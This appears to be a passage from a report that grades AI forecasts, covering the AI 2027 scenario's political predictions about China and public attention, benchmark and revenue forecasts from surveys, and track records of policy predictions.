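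China's response is one of the scenario's clearest political errors. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognizes AI's importance in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for compute. The project saw no sign of this by August. The scenario's technical predictions about China were more accurate. The project still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, and the predicted six-month gap between Chinese and American models was about right. The political error matters for regulation because the US has more room to slow down if the Chinese government is not racing at full speed.

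The project's biggest error was about public attention. The survey it followed showed no increase, although the project's staff felt that people were talking about AI much more. One reader replied that the survey deserves more trust than forecasters' impressions, because forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. The November exit poll suggests that the survey missed something, since many voters in both parties called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. Voters can care about AI without calling it the country's most important problem. Public attention has no direct effect on how fast AI improves, and the project may leave it out of future estimates of pace.

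Many of the political events in the AI 2027 scenario are not due yet. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a scenario in which China steals the leading company's model in early 2027, the US government becomes much more involved that year, and the two countries make a deal in 2028. The US government intervened earlier than the scenario suggests when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Lifland also says that the team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic. The slowdown in the published version lasts only a few months.

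### Other forecasts that have come due

Forecasters have generally predicted benchmark scores better than revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
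| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |

An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey listed the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the error came mainly from expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew nearly fivefold.

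Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet those with later dates scored about as well. Two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree about whether high scores bring AGI closer, so accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence for anyone's AGI date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of 413 forecasters, project staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo ranked 10th, 16th and 41st. The staff were especially good at forecasting hacking and public attention. The project's new survey asks about benchmarks, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion at the end of 2026, so it can test near-term judgement but provides no AGI dates for 2027 to 2030.

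Revenue forecasts for 2026 were too low again. According to Epoch AI, investor reports suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times and Anthropic for 4 times or less, but Anthropic's annualized revenue had already grown about 7 times by the end of July. In January, Ajeya Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion in December. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August.

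Cotra's capability forecast became outdated even faster. In January, she expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours at 50% success. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also underestimated progress on a set of hard programming problems. They expected the best AI to solve 33% of them by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that 33% meant five of the 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

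Expertise has not clearly made forecasts more accurate. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Older forecasts have been more accurate about spending than about algorithmic progress. In a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's February grading, Scott Alexander credits Cotra and Tom Davidson with more or less predicting the data-centre boom. But Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. A forecast can therefore be right about economic incentives and still predict AGI far too late.

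Forecasts of early AGI have also been wrong in places. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of its eight main predictions, three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The eighth, that open models would fade, clearly failed. This matters for regulation because a government has less control over AI that anyone can download.

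Scored forecasts of policy are rare. Since 2018, the State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions, 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Of the seven it labels as policy, three were hits, three were partly right and one was a miss. One hit, that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, was a fairly safe prediction. The report also predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some 2026 elections and graded it as partly right before the November vote. Voters then passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres.

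In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, forecasters gave a 1% chance in December 2025 that the US would pass a substantive AI law before January 1, 2026. That was an easy judgement with three weeks left, and it is almost no help in predicting what a new Congress will do in 2027. None of the scored predictions concerned a binding limit on AI development, so a forecaster who gives such a limit a 25% chance has no track record to check that estimate against.
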